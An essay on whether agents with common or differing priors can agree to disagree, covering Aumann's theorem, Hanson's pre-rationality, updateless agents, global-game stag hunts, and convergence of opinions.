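The philosopher Harvey Lederman gives a further reply in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. The usual one-sentence version of the theorem omits four assumptions that the proof uses. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that they update on it by Bayes' rule, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman shows that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if any one of these assumptions fails.

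Lederman's first example has six states and two agents, Evens and Odds, who consider whether the state is even. Evens always has a uniform prior and learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, so Evens's posterior is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states, Odds also has a uniform prior, which gives a posterior of 1/3. In the last three, Odds has a different prior, with 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others, so the posterior is (2/9)/(6/9), or 1/3 again.

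If the true state is 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. The theorem doesn't apply because it isn't common knowledge that their priors are the same. Odds thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where Odds has the other prior.

The usual reason for assuming common priors is that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Lederman argues that this supports the claim that people share a prior, but not the claim that they know which prior they share. Public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against common priors than Morris's argument suggests.

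### Should rational agents have the same prior?

The Harsanyi doctrine holds that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. In the 1987 paper, Aumann defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. It makes sense to ask an expert for a probability, but not for what one's tastes should be. People also criticise each other for wishful thinking, which suggests that they expect probabilities to be based on something other than personal preference.

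Aumann's other argument is that models without the assumption explain too much. In the following game, the column player pays the row player the amount shown, and a negative number means that the row player pays:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Playing top guarantees the row player at least 1, and playing left guarantees that the column player loses no more than 1. Game theorists therefore expect top and left. But suppose each player always thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 9. Each then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, and neither wants to switch to the safe option. They expect to win 6 in total, even though one player's gain is always the other's loss. Aumann adds that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better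 than some other action and sometimes worse), suitable priors can make each player expect nearly their highest payoff in the table.

Morris asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from an individual's choices. As Hédoin reports the debate, the worry that the right choice of priors could explain anything applies equally to preferences, which economists routinely allow to vary. This is a good answer to the complaint about explaining too much, but it doesn't fully answer the point about expert advice. That point, though, shows only that some priors are better than others, and there could still be several that nobody has grounds to criticise.

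Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions whether the assumption has a clear meaning. If the prior describes the players' beliefs before they received their information, then whether those beliefs were the same is a factual question, and there is little reason to expect that they were. If the model is only a compact way of writing down the players' present beliefs about each other, there was no earlier time and the prior is a by-product of the notation, so saying that the players share one seems to tell us nothing about them.

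Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If players with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior, even if there was never a time when they knew nothing. Hédoin objects that this is circular, because the first premise is just an informal statement of the common prior assumption. The objection seems right, since Aumann's reply explains what the assumption means but gives no new reason to accept it.

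Later work gave the assumption a meaning in terms of present beliefs. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, credits Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg with proving that players lack a common prior exactly when they could make a bet that every player expects to profit from, whatever their private information. So an observer could in principle detect different priors without referring to the past. This answers Gul's charge that the assumption is meaningless, but doesn't settle whether rational players must share a prior.

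Hédoin also argues that even if there were a rule for forming rational priors, such as "prefer the simplest hypothesis", Ann should use it to predict what Bob will do only if she expects Bob to use it too. The right probability depends on Bob's beliefs, and so on whether he applies the rule. For lotteries or the weather, Ann could apply it without thinking about anyone else. Hédoin suggests that when people do share a prior about social matters, it may be because they know they belong to the same community.

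### When the priors differ

The steps in Aumann's proof that derive each agent's posterior use only that agent's prior, so they still hold when A and B have different priors, p_A and p_B. They give a = p_A(E | P) and b = p_B(E | P). Posteriors that are common knowledge can therefore differ, but only by as much as the two priors differ on the probability of E given P.

Suppose that in the four-state example B had started by thinking state 1 twice as likely as each of the others, with a prior of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. B's posterior in {1, 2, 3} would then be 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, which would happen to equal A's, despite their different priors. Once B announced 1/2, both could rule out state 4, where B would have announced 1. When A then repeated 1/2, B could rule out state 3, and B's posterior would rise to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, while A's stayed at 1/2. Neither would have anything left to learn from the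 other, so they would disagree by 1/6 indefinitely.

Hellman develops this into a general theory. Many priors can lead to the same posteriors, so Hellman picks one for each player such that averaging B's posteriors, weighted by A's prior, gives B's prior, and vice versa. If the players' estimates of a quantity are common knowledge, those estimates differ by exactly ε, the difference between the quantity's expected values under these two priors. Aumann's theorem is the case where ε is zero for every quantity. Even when the priors differ, ε can be zero for some quantities, and the players cannot agree to disagree about those.

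This shows that some outcomes are impossible even without a common prior, though people sometimes claim that anything can happen. Hellman also finds that in most kinds of two-player model, common priors are extremely rare among the possible combinations of beliefs. This is a mathematical result, so someone who thinks rationality requires a common prior could reply that most of those combinations are irrational.

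### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson tries to derive common priors without assuming that equal information requires equal beliefs. The argument starts from what an agent believes about how it got its prior. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson gives the example of learning that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to reverse the change, so some origins seem to undermine a prior.

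Standard models cannot represent such thoughts because they assume that everyone's prior is common knowledge from the start. Hanson therefore builds a larger model, in which each state combines an ordinary state of the world with an assignment p = (p₁, …, p_N) of priors to the N agents. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these combined states. It represents what an agent would have believed before learning anyone's prior, including its own. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

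Write qᵢ for agent i's pre-prior, Ẽ for the event E in the larger model, and p̃ᵢ for agent i's ordinary prior carried over to that model, so that p̃ᵢ(Ẽ | p) = pᵢ(E). Hanson's consistency condition, called pre-rationality, is

qᵢ(Ẽ | p) = p̃ᵢ(Ẽ | p)

The agent's prior must be what it would have got by taking its pre-prior and updating on the fact that the agents received these particular priors. Substituting the definition of p̃ᵢ gives

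qᵢ(Ẽ | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

The left side depends on everyone's prior, but the right side depends only on agent i's. So according to agent i's pre-prior, once agent i's own prior is known, the other agents' priors provide no further information about E. Agent i's own prior is informative, because under the pre-prior, E must be more likely in situations where agent i would have had a prior that gave E a higher probability.

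Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. To put numbers on it, let A's prior for an infinite universe be 0.7 and B's be 0.3. Then A's pre-prior must satisfy two equations:

- q_A(infinite | A has 0.7 and B has 0.3) = 0.7
- q_A(infinite | A has 0.3 and B has 0.7) = 0.3

Suppose A thinks that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe. A would then learn nothing about the universe from finding out who got which prior, and the two probabilities would have to be equal. The probabilities differ, so A must reject that assumption and believe that its own prior is correlated with the size of the universe in a way that B's is not. B must believe the reverse, which means they must disagree about where their priors came from.

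Few ordinary explanations of people's beliefs would support either side. If a tendency to optimism is genetic, for example, the rules of inheritance treat siblings symmetrically, and nobody inherits an optimistic gene because optimism happens to be warranted. Hanson concludes that if agents largely agree about how they came by their priors, those priors must be identical. One might object that people learn about genetics only long after they have acquired a prior. Hanson answers by adding background information B to both sides of the condition:

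qᵢ(Ẽ | p₁, …, p_N, B̃) = pᵢ(E | B)

The argument then works in the same way for agents who have learned B.

### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, challenged Hanson with an example that Abram Demski discusses in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about how other coins land. If it knows that the tosses are unrelated, it cannot be pre-rational with either prior.

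Dai took this to show that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it, which may be false. Hanson denied that the condition depends on having a rational creator, and said the point was to consider the information in how one was created. Demski reads Hanson as saying that someone who learns that chance made them unusually optimistic should move towards the average for the species, rather than treat the inherited bias as wisdom, and will be pre-rational after this correction. Demski agrees that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though it breaks no law of probability.

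Dai's stronger complaint is that Hanson doesn't explain how an agent that isn't pre-rational could become so. The robot's prior gives it no reason to correct itself, and the condition doesn't tell it what to change. Hanson replied that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that constraints are still worth collecting one at a time. Demski answered that Dai was asking about a much more specific case, a robot that is already rational by the usual standards. Demski compares pre-rationality to Nash equilibrium, which John Nash could reasonably define before anyone had explained how players would reach one. But if nobody ever found a way to become pre-rational, that would count against pre-rationality as a requirement of rationality.

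Demski also doubts that pre-priors can have any authority over agents that don't have them. The robot acts on its prior, and a theorist adds the pre-prior to criticise that prior. Demski suggests building the correction into the agent's beliefs from the start. If cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's memory, for instance, its designers could give it beliefs that lead it to repair itself when it finds evidence of a hit. That would work for faults the designers foresaw, but two agents built by different designers might still end up with different priors.

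### Updateless agents and the common prior

For updateless agents, a common prior is most useful when they also have common goals. Suppose that A and B both have prior P and utility function U. For either of them, the value of a joint policy in which A follows π_A and B follows π_B is

Σₒ P(o | π_A, π_B) × U(o)

This expression is the same whichever agent evaluates it, so A and B rank all joint policies the same way. They may still have to break a tie, as the numbered copies did when two policies would win the prize. Each must also expect the other to carry out its part, and Lederman's example shows that two agents can share a prior, and both know they do, without this being common knowledge. In a stag hunt the goals differ slightly, since each hunter cares about its own catch, but both still rank mutual stag first.

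The agreement theorem helps updateless agents much less, because it concerns posteriors, and they don't choose by their posteriors. In the two-player mugging, the agents can have common knowledge that their posteriors are equal once the coin has landed heads, yet one still pays and the other refuses. If they had shared a prior, they wouldn't have needed the theorem, because they could have judged joint policies by that prior from the start, even if they later received different evidence.

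Updatelessness also changes the dispute between Gul and Aumann. Only posteriors affect what ordinary players do, so their prior can be regarded as a by-product of the notation. But an updateless agent uses its prior every time it acts, so whether two such agents have the same prior is a question about how they work, and the answer affects their behaviour.

On the other hand, it becomes less clear that the prior is a belief that could be mistaken. Hanson notes in his blog post that expected utility depends only on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so an agent's prior can be changed without altering its decisions if its utilities are adjusted to match. In the mugging, an agent with a prior of 0.05 on tails makes the same choices as one with a prior of 0.5 that cares 19 times as much about a dollar on heads as about a dollar on tails. Hanson replies that probability and importance mean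 different things, so theorists can't exchange them at will. That is convincing for an agent that doesn't yet know how the coin landed. But an updateless agent still gives weight to tails after it has seen heads, when it no longer believes that tails is possible. By then the weight looks more like a measure of how much the agent cares about what would have happened, and Aumann's comparison with expert advice is less convincing. Demski notes that it seems reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they differ only through genetic chance, but not to average their values.

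Hanson's argument may therefore not persuade an updateless agent that already has a prior. Judged by that prior, its chosen policy is at least as good as any it would choose under a different prior. If Dai's robot were updateless and learned that its programmer had tossed a coin, it would have no reason to adopt the other prior, or an average of the two, unless its original policy already provided for such a discovery. It could have a reason to change its prior if another agent would cooperate only with a robot that did so.

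## How much do differences in priors matter in a stag hunt?

Two updateless agents with different priors can coordinate in a stag hunt, depending on how far apart the priors are and whether the agents know about the difference. Economists have worked out how much disagreement it takes to change the outcome for updating agents, and their results carry over to updateless ones because a stag hunt has no linked branches.

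### Small doubts with a common prior

A stag hunt has two equilibria when its payoffs are common knowledge, but Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little doubt about the payoffs can leave only one. In their model, called a global game, the players have a common prior, and each receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal of how much cooperation is worth. Each player then cooperates only if their signal is above some threshold.

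Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* explains why this favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player whose signal is exactly at the threshold doesn't know whether the partner's signal is above or below it, and the probability that it is above approaches 1/2 as the signals become more accurate. The threshold therefore settles where the risky action is only just worth taking against a partner equally likely to take either action. In Skyrms's game, this leads both players to hunt hare.

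Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked in 1997 which equilibria survive every kind of small doubt about payoffs, including kinds that don't involve noisy signals. They called an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are very probably the original ones, under a common prior, has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour. *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2005) notes that the risk-dominant equilibrium is robust in coordination games with two players and two actions. So with a common prior, both approaches favour mutual hare in Skyrms's game.

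### Optimism about the partner

Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, dropped the common prior from a global game. Two players each decide whether to invest in a joint project:

| | Partner invests | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Player stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The number θ (theta) is the value of investing together. Whatever the partner does, investing is best if θ is above 1, and staying out is best if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt.

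Neither player sees θ. Player i sees the signal

xᵢ = θ + ε × ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is a random error between −1 and 1, and ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the noise. Beforehand, both players think θ equally likely to be anywhere in a wide interval. Each thinks its own signal is right on average, so after seeing it, the player's best estimate of θ is simply xᵢ. The players may disagree about how the errors behave, and their beliefs about this are common knowledge.

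The disagreement matters through a single number, q = Prᵢ(ηⱼ > ηᵢ), the probability a player assigns to its partner's signal being higher than its own. Izmalkov and Yildiz assume that q is the same for both players. If the players had a common prior, q would have to be 1/2, because the two signals cannot each be more likely than not to be the higher one. Without a common prior, q can be anything between 0 and 1.

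Izmalkov and Yildiz prove that a player invests if xᵢ + q is above 1 and stays out if it is below 1. To see why, suppose that both players invest whenever their signals are above some cut-off x̂. A player whose signal is x̂ expects θ to be x̂. With probability 1 − q, the partner stays out because its signal is lower, which reduces the investor's payoff by 1. Investing is therefore worth x̂ − (1 − q). Staying out is worth 0, and a player at the cut-off must be indifferent, so x̂ = 1 − q.

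A second proof doesn't assume cut-offs or even an equilibrium, which is useful here because players without a common prior have less reason to expect each other to play an equilibrium. Players certainly invest if their signal is above 1 and stay out if it is below 0. A player whose signal is just under 1 thinks the partner's signal is above 1 with probability nearly q. Investing is therefore worth at least about 1 − (1 − q) = q, which is positive, so this player invests too. Players with slightly lower signals then have a reason to invest, and the argument continues down to 1 − q. A similar argument starting from 0 shows that players stay out at every signal below 1 − q. The choice is undetermined only at a signal of exactly 1 − q.

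The result does not depend on ε, the size of the noise. However accurate the signals are, q affects the players' choices as much as the project's value does.

### Skyrms's stag hunt in this model

Skyrms's game fits this model if we subtract 3 from every payoff and divide by 4, which doesn't change the hunters' preferences. The payoffs are then 0.25 for hunting stag together, −0.75 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hare, so θ is 0.25. If the noise is small, both hunters receive signals close to 0.25. They hunt stag if q is above 0.75 and hare if it is below. With a common prior, q is 0.5, so they hunt hare.

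The hunters can agree almost exactly about the payoffs and still have a q above 0.75. Suppose each thinks that its own signal has almost no error and that its partner's error is about 0.1 with probability 0.9 and about −0.9 with probability 0.1. The partner's error then averages zero, but q is 0.9. If ε is 0.001, both hunters are sure that both signals are within about 0.001 of the truth, and they both hunt stag.

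Or each hunter may think that the partner's signal tends to be slightly too high. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, q reaches 0.75 when the supposed bias is about 0.95 standard deviations of a single error. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a bias of less than 0.001 is enough. Izmalkov and Yildiz make the same point for a game with many players, where halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the bias. A tiny disagreement can therefore matter most when the hunters are almost certain of the payoffs.

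The hunters in these examples can't both be right about whose signal will be higher, but their optimism gets each of them 4 instead of 3. Shared pessimism has an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. If q were 0.1, two players would stay out of a project with a θ of 0.85, although investing together would give each of them 0.85 and investing alone would lose only 0.15.

### When one agent is more optimistic than the other

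Now suppose the players have different values of q, q_A for A and q_B for B, and that these values and the beliefs behind them are common knowledge. Izmalkov and Yildiz remark that the cut-offs still converge as the noise vanishes, and a short calculation shows why.

Let the cut-offs be x̂_A and x̂_B, and let d = (x̂_B − x̂_A)/ε be the gap between them measured in units of noise. When A's signal is exactly at its cut-off, B's signal is x̂_A + ε(η_B − η_A), so B invests if η_B − η_A is greater than d. The same reasoning applies to B, which gives two conditions:

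x̂_A = 1 − Pr_A(η_B − η_A > d)

x̂_B = 1 − Pr_B(η_A − η_B > −d)

Two errors between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. If d were greater than 2, A would be sure at its cut-off that B would stay out, so x̂_A would be 1. B would be sure at its own cut-off that A would invest, so x̂_B would be 0. But d would then be negative, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, d can't be less than −2. The cut-offs are therefore never more than 2ε apart, and they meet as the noise vanishes.

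At the meeting point, the two probabilities in the conditions must be equal. They are q_A and q_B when d is 0, and increasing d lowers the first and raises the second. They therefore become equal at some value q* between q_A and q_B, and both cut-offs approach 1 − q*. To illustrate, suppose each agent thinks that the difference between the errors roughly follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width:

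| q_A | q_B | q* | Shared cut-off | Play when θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Both hunt stag |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Both hunt stag |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.29 | Both hunt hare |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both hunt hare |

In the second row, B hunts stag although its q is only 0.6. B knows that A's cut-off is a little lower than its own, so when B's signal is at B's cut-off, B thinks there is a 78% chance that A will hunt stag.

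The agents can choose differently only if θ lies in a band at most 4ε wide around the cut-offs, so they almost never do when the noise is small. In this game, a known difference in priors helps determine which equilibrium the agents play, but it does not by itself cause mismatched play.

A difference in priors can make the agents miscoordinate if they don't know about it. Let q_A be 0.8 and q_B be 0.6 again, but suppose each agent wrongly assumes the other has the same q. A then uses a cut-off of 0.2 and B a cut-off of 0.4. When θ is 0.25, A hunts stag alone, whereas both would have hunted hare if they had known about the difference.

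### How rare types spread their influence

Players can doubt the payoffs for reasons other than noisy signals. Oyama and Tercieux return to Kajii and Morris's wider question, but let each player have a separate prior. They consider nearby games in which every player thinks it very likely that the payoffs are those of the original game, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up to some finite level. They prove that, leaving aside games with exceptional payoffs, an equilibrium is robust only if it is the sole rationalizable outcome. An outcome is rationalizable if it survives when players repeatedly discard any action that could not be best against what the others might still do. Hunters in a stag hunt can't discard either action, because each is best against a partner who does the same. So neither mutual stag nor mutual hare is robust.

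A very unlikely type of player can influence everyone else. *On the Strategic Impact of an Event under Non-Common Priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2008) gives an example that can be restated as a stag hunt with private numbers. One hunter receives a number k and the other receives k + 1, where each k = 0, 1, 2, … has probability δ(1 − δ)ᵏ. A hunter with the number 0 hunts stag whatever the partner does. All other hunters have Skyrms's payoffs. The hunters agree on all this, but each thinks itself r times as likely as its partner to get the higher number.

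A hunter with the number 1 knows that the partner has 0 or 2. Comparing the two possibilities under the hunter's own prior gives the partner a probability of

r / (r + 1 − δ)

of having 0. If this is above 0.75, the hunter hunts stag, because a partner with 0 certainly will. A hunter with the number 2 knows that the partner has 1 or 3, and the same formula gives the probability of 1. Hunters with the number 1 hunt stag, so those with the number 2 do too. The argument passes in this way to every number.

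Suppose δ is 0.01, so there is only a 1% chance that one of the hunters is devoted to stag. If r is 4, the formula gives 0.80, and every hunter hunts stag. With a common prior, r is 1, so the formula gives just over 0.50 and the argument stops at the number 1. Stag would spread in this example with a common prior only if the chance of a devoted hunter were more than two in three.

Hare hunting spreads much more easily than stag hunting. If hunters with the number 0 always hunt hare instead, the others need only a 25% chance that their partner will hunt hare to do the same, so hare hunting can spread even under a common prior. This is why small doubts favour hare under a common prior but can favour either choice without one.

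Higher levels of knowledge don't prevent the spread. A hunter with a large number knows that neither hunter is devoted, that the partner knows this, and so on for many levels. If we require at least a 99% chance that the hunters know this to ten levels, δ has to fall to about 0.0009, but the formula hardly changes, and every hunter still hunts stag when r is 4.

### How large the disagreement must be

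In the example, stag spreads if r is greater than 3(1 − δ), which is close to 3 when devoted hunters are rare. Each hunter must then be about 75% sure of getting the higher number, and so of having a partner one step closer to the devoted type. The threshold was the same in the global game, where each hunter had to be more than 75% sure that the partner's signal was higher. If a shared stag were worth 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be 60%, and an r of about 1.5 would be enough.

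Oyama and Tercieux show that no other example could do better. If r is the largest ratio between the two players' prior probabilities for the same state of the world, a type with probability δ can't spread an action that needs more confidence than r / (r + 1 − δ). Their earlier paper proves a matching result about robustness, which implies that mutual hare in Skyrms's game remains robust as long as r is below 3.

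Few people disagree by a factor of three about ordinary matters, but this limit has to hold for every state, including very improbable ones. Priors that agree closely about most things can therefore exceed it. For example, two bell curves with slightly different centres look almost identical, but far enough from the centre, one is more than three times as high as the other.

Oyama and Tercieux also consider an observer whose prior differs from both players'. In a stag hunt, without a limit on disagreement, such an observer can't rule out a high probability that one hunter will hunt stag alone. Suppose each hunter privately sees a picture of a stag or a hare and is 90% sure that the partner sees the same picture. Each does best to hunt the animal in the picture, since the chance that the partner will hunt stag is 90% after a stag picture and 10% after a hare picture. An observer who thinks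 the pictures usually differ will expect the hunters to choose different animals. If the observer is right, the hunters will usually fail to coordinate even though they share a prior about the pictures, because that prior is badly wrong.

Recent work on robustness still assumes a common prior. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) extend Kajii and Morris's approach to games in which the players are already unsure of the payoffs. One of their examples uses the same payoffs as Izmalkov and Yildiz's project. The possible values of θ run in small steps from just below 1 towards 0, and each player can usually narrow θ down only to two neighbouring values. When the steps are small enough, the game has three equilibria in which the players don't randomise: always invest, never invest, or invest only when θ is high enough. Morris and Ui prove that the third is robust. If neighbouring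 values are almost equally likely, its cut-off is close to 0.5, as in the global game with a common prior. When θ is 0.25, the players therefore don't invest, which again corresponds to hunting hare.

### What current beliefs reveal about priors

Two agents who have already received evidence might try to find out whether they started from the same prior by comparing their current beliefs about the facts (the first level), their beliefs about each other's first-level beliefs (the second level), and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of levels can settle the question if there are finitely many possible states and the agents' priors rule out the same ones. For any finite number of levels, there is a model with a common prior in which, at some state, the agents have exactly the same beliefs up to that level as these two do.

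In Lipman's example, A gives one of two possibilities a probability of 2/3 and B gives it 1/3. Call the possibilities heads and tails. Neither agent has any private information, and their probabilities are common knowledge, so their priors must differ. Now replace this with eight equally likely states, four with heads (H1 to H4) and four with tails (T1 to T4). Each agent learns only which group contains the true state:

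| A's groups | A's probability of heads | B's groups | B's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, T1 | 2/3 | H1, T1, T2 | 1/3 |
| H3, H4, T2 | 2/3 | H2, T3, T4 | 1/3 |
| T3, T4 | 0 | H3, H4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is H1. A's probability of heads is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, as before. A thinks the state could be H1, H2 or T1, and B's probability would be 1/3 in all of them, so A is sure of B's probability. B is likewise sure of A's. The first two levels therefore match the original, although the agents now have a common prior. The third level differs because A thinks the state might be H2, in which case B would think it might be T3, and in T3 A would be certain of tails. Lipman extends the match to more levels by adding more states.

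The beliefs match only at a particular state, after the agents have received their information. Ex ante, the models are very different. A never learns that the coin landed tails in the original model, but has a 25% chance of learning it in the version with eight states, and that chance stays at 25% however many states Lipman's construction adds. Lipman also warns that agents whose beliefs match for many levels may still behave very differently.

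The game with private numbers shows how this fits with Oyama and Tercieux's result. With r at 4 and δ at 0.01, a hunter with the number 50 thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner has 49. A common prior could produce the same current beliefs for every hunter, at every level, if each hunter were equally likely to get the higher number and small numbers were much more common. But the chance of a devoted hunter would then have been about 75% from the start, instead of 1%.

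Those starting probabilities can still matter to updateless hunters after they have their numbers. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor asks a hunter for $1 whenever neither hunter is devoted. When one of them is devoted, the predictor gives the hunter $10 if the hunter would have paid when neither was. If the hunter's prior probability that one of them is devoted is 1%, a policy of paying is worth 0.01 × $10 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.89. If it is 75%, the policy is worth $7.25. Two updateless hunters who both have the number 50 could therefore have the same current beliefs at every level, yet the one with the 1% prior would refuse to pay and the one with the 75% prior would pay.

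The ex ante comparison seems to be the relevant one for updateless agents, although neither Lipman nor Oyama and Tercieux discuss them. Even if an updateless agent examined its partner's current beliefs to any finite depth, it would still need to know the partner's prior to be sure how the partner would weigh linked branches.

### Experiments with people

In 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels published a laboratory test of global games. As Szkup and Trevino describe it, subjects played in groups of 15 for 16 rounds. In each round they chose between a safe and a risky action in ten separate situations before learning any of the results. Izmalkov and Yildiz report that subjects took the risky action at significantly lower values than a common prior predicts, and that the gap was much larger when subjects knew the payoffs exactly. Both findings fit a q above 1/2.

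Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of the signals in a simpler game, with 202 students at New York University who each played 50 rounds with the same partner. The safe action paid 0. The risky action cost 18 tokens and paid θ if it succeeded. θ was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. When θ was between 0 and 100, the risky action succeeded only if both players chose it. Players who trusted each other completely would choose it whenever θ was above 18. The risk-dominant threshold was 36, because a 50% chance of receiving 36 tokens is worth 18, which equals the cost.

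Over 90% of the students who received noisy signals used a threshold, choosing the safe action below it and the risky one above it. The averages over the last 25 rounds were:

| Standard deviation of signal error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when students also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No single prediction | 21.07 | Not tested |
| **1** | 35.31 | 27.42 | 19.24 |
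| **10** | 28.31 | 40.37 | 29.36 |
| **20** | 18.73 | 36.23 | 39.85 |

The students cooperated most readily when their signals were accurate, although the theory predicts that more accurate signals will make players more cautious. When they knew θ exactly, more than three quarters of them used the ideal threshold of 18. When their signals had a standard deviation of 1, they earned an average of 34.54 tokens a round, compared with the 23.62 they would have earned at the predicted threshold.

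The thresholds give a rough estimate of how much the students trusted each other. With accurate signals, a player at the threshold is indifferent between cooperating and not, so the threshold multiplied by the chance that the partner cooperates equals 18. A threshold of 27.42 implies a chance of about 66%, and 19.24 implies about 94%, whereas a common prior would give about 50%.

Students in some sessions also had to estimate θ and the probability that their partner had taken the risky action. With the most accurate signals, their estimates of θ were off by only 1.19 on average, so overestimating the payoffs doesn't explain why they cooperated. But they were more optimistic about their partners than the theory predicts. With the least accurate signals, they were more pessimistic than it predicts. In both cases, their expectations were close to what other students actually did, so both the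 optimism and pessimism were largely self-fulfilling.

Szkup and Trevino found similarly low thresholds when they changed the pairs every round and kept the signals accurate, which suggests that playing with the same partner throughout did not cause the low thresholds. Most of the standard models of imperfect reasoning they used to try to explain the results predict that thresholds will approach 36 as signals improve, which is the opposite of what happened.

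The results show that people can be far more optimistic about each other than the benchmark allows, but not that they have different priors. Izmalkov and Yildiz explain such optimism by dropping the common prior. Szkup and Trevino keep it and suggest that players misjudge how their partners interpret or use their signals. We can't tell from the reported beliefs which explanation is right, because the students said how likely their partners were to cooperate but not why they thought so.

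## Does shared evidence remove the disagreement?

If two updating agents with different priors observe the same things for years, a classic theorem guarantees that they will usually end up with the same expectations about what they will see next. For updateless agents, shared evidence helps only in some situations, depending on whether the branches are linked.

### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who watch the same sequence unfold will come to agree about its future if they agree on which events are possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarise the theorem this way in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

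*Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in QuantEcon's online economics course, gives the precise statement. Let P and Q be the agents' priors over endless sequences of observations. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event. If Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero, then dₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability 1 according to Q. If the two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, both agents are certain from the start that they will come to agree.

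The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P assign to the observations so far, which converges to a positive limit. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, new observations hardly favour either prior, so both agents must be predicting them in nearly the same way.

In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic and an optimist watch a coin. The sceptic starts as if it had seen one head and eight tails, and the optimist as if it had seen eight heads and one tail. After n tosses with k heads, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 9), and the optimist's is (k + 8)/(n + 9). The gap is 7/(n + 9) whatever k is, so it falls from 0.78 at the start to about 0.01 after 600 tosses.

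Full agreement takes much longer, because dₙ also covers events such as the long-run share of heads exceeding 64%. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, dₙ started at 0.99 and was still 0.23 after 600 tosses. By QuantEcon's approximation, it would take about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

Shared evidence removes the disagreement only if the agents agree about which endless sequences of observations are possible, not just which finite ones. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 40% of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses could happen, but each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other expects. Their predictions never move closer, because each attributes every surprise to luck.

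### When agents are unsure how to read the evidence

The theorem is about future observations, but agents often care about a fact for which those observations are only indirect evidence. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that agents can fail to agree about such a fact even when they are almost sure how to interpret the evidence.

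Their main example can be retold with two hunters, A and B, who want to know whether stags are plentiful or scarce this year. A's prior that they are plentiful is 1/3, and B's is 2/3. Each day they examine one track together and see whether it is fresh or old. A expects 70% of tracks to be fresh if stags are plentiful and 30% if they are scarce. B expects 75% and 25%.

If both were certain of their figures, they would end up agreeing. If 70% of the tracks were fresh, B would attribute the small shortfall to chance and conclude that stags were plentiful. But suppose each hunter also gives a tiny probability to the hypothesis that tracks carry no information about stags, and that any share of fresh tracks is equally likely in either kind of year. After enough tracks, chance can no longer explain even a small discrepancy. A then concludes that stags are plentiful, while B decides that the tracks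 are useless and returns to its prior.

| Long-run share of fresh tracks | A's probability of plentiful | B's probability of plentiful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | Almost 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **30%** | Almost 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **75%** | 1/3 | Almost 1 | 2/3 |
| **25%** | 1/3 | Almost 0 | 1/3 |
| **Anything else** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

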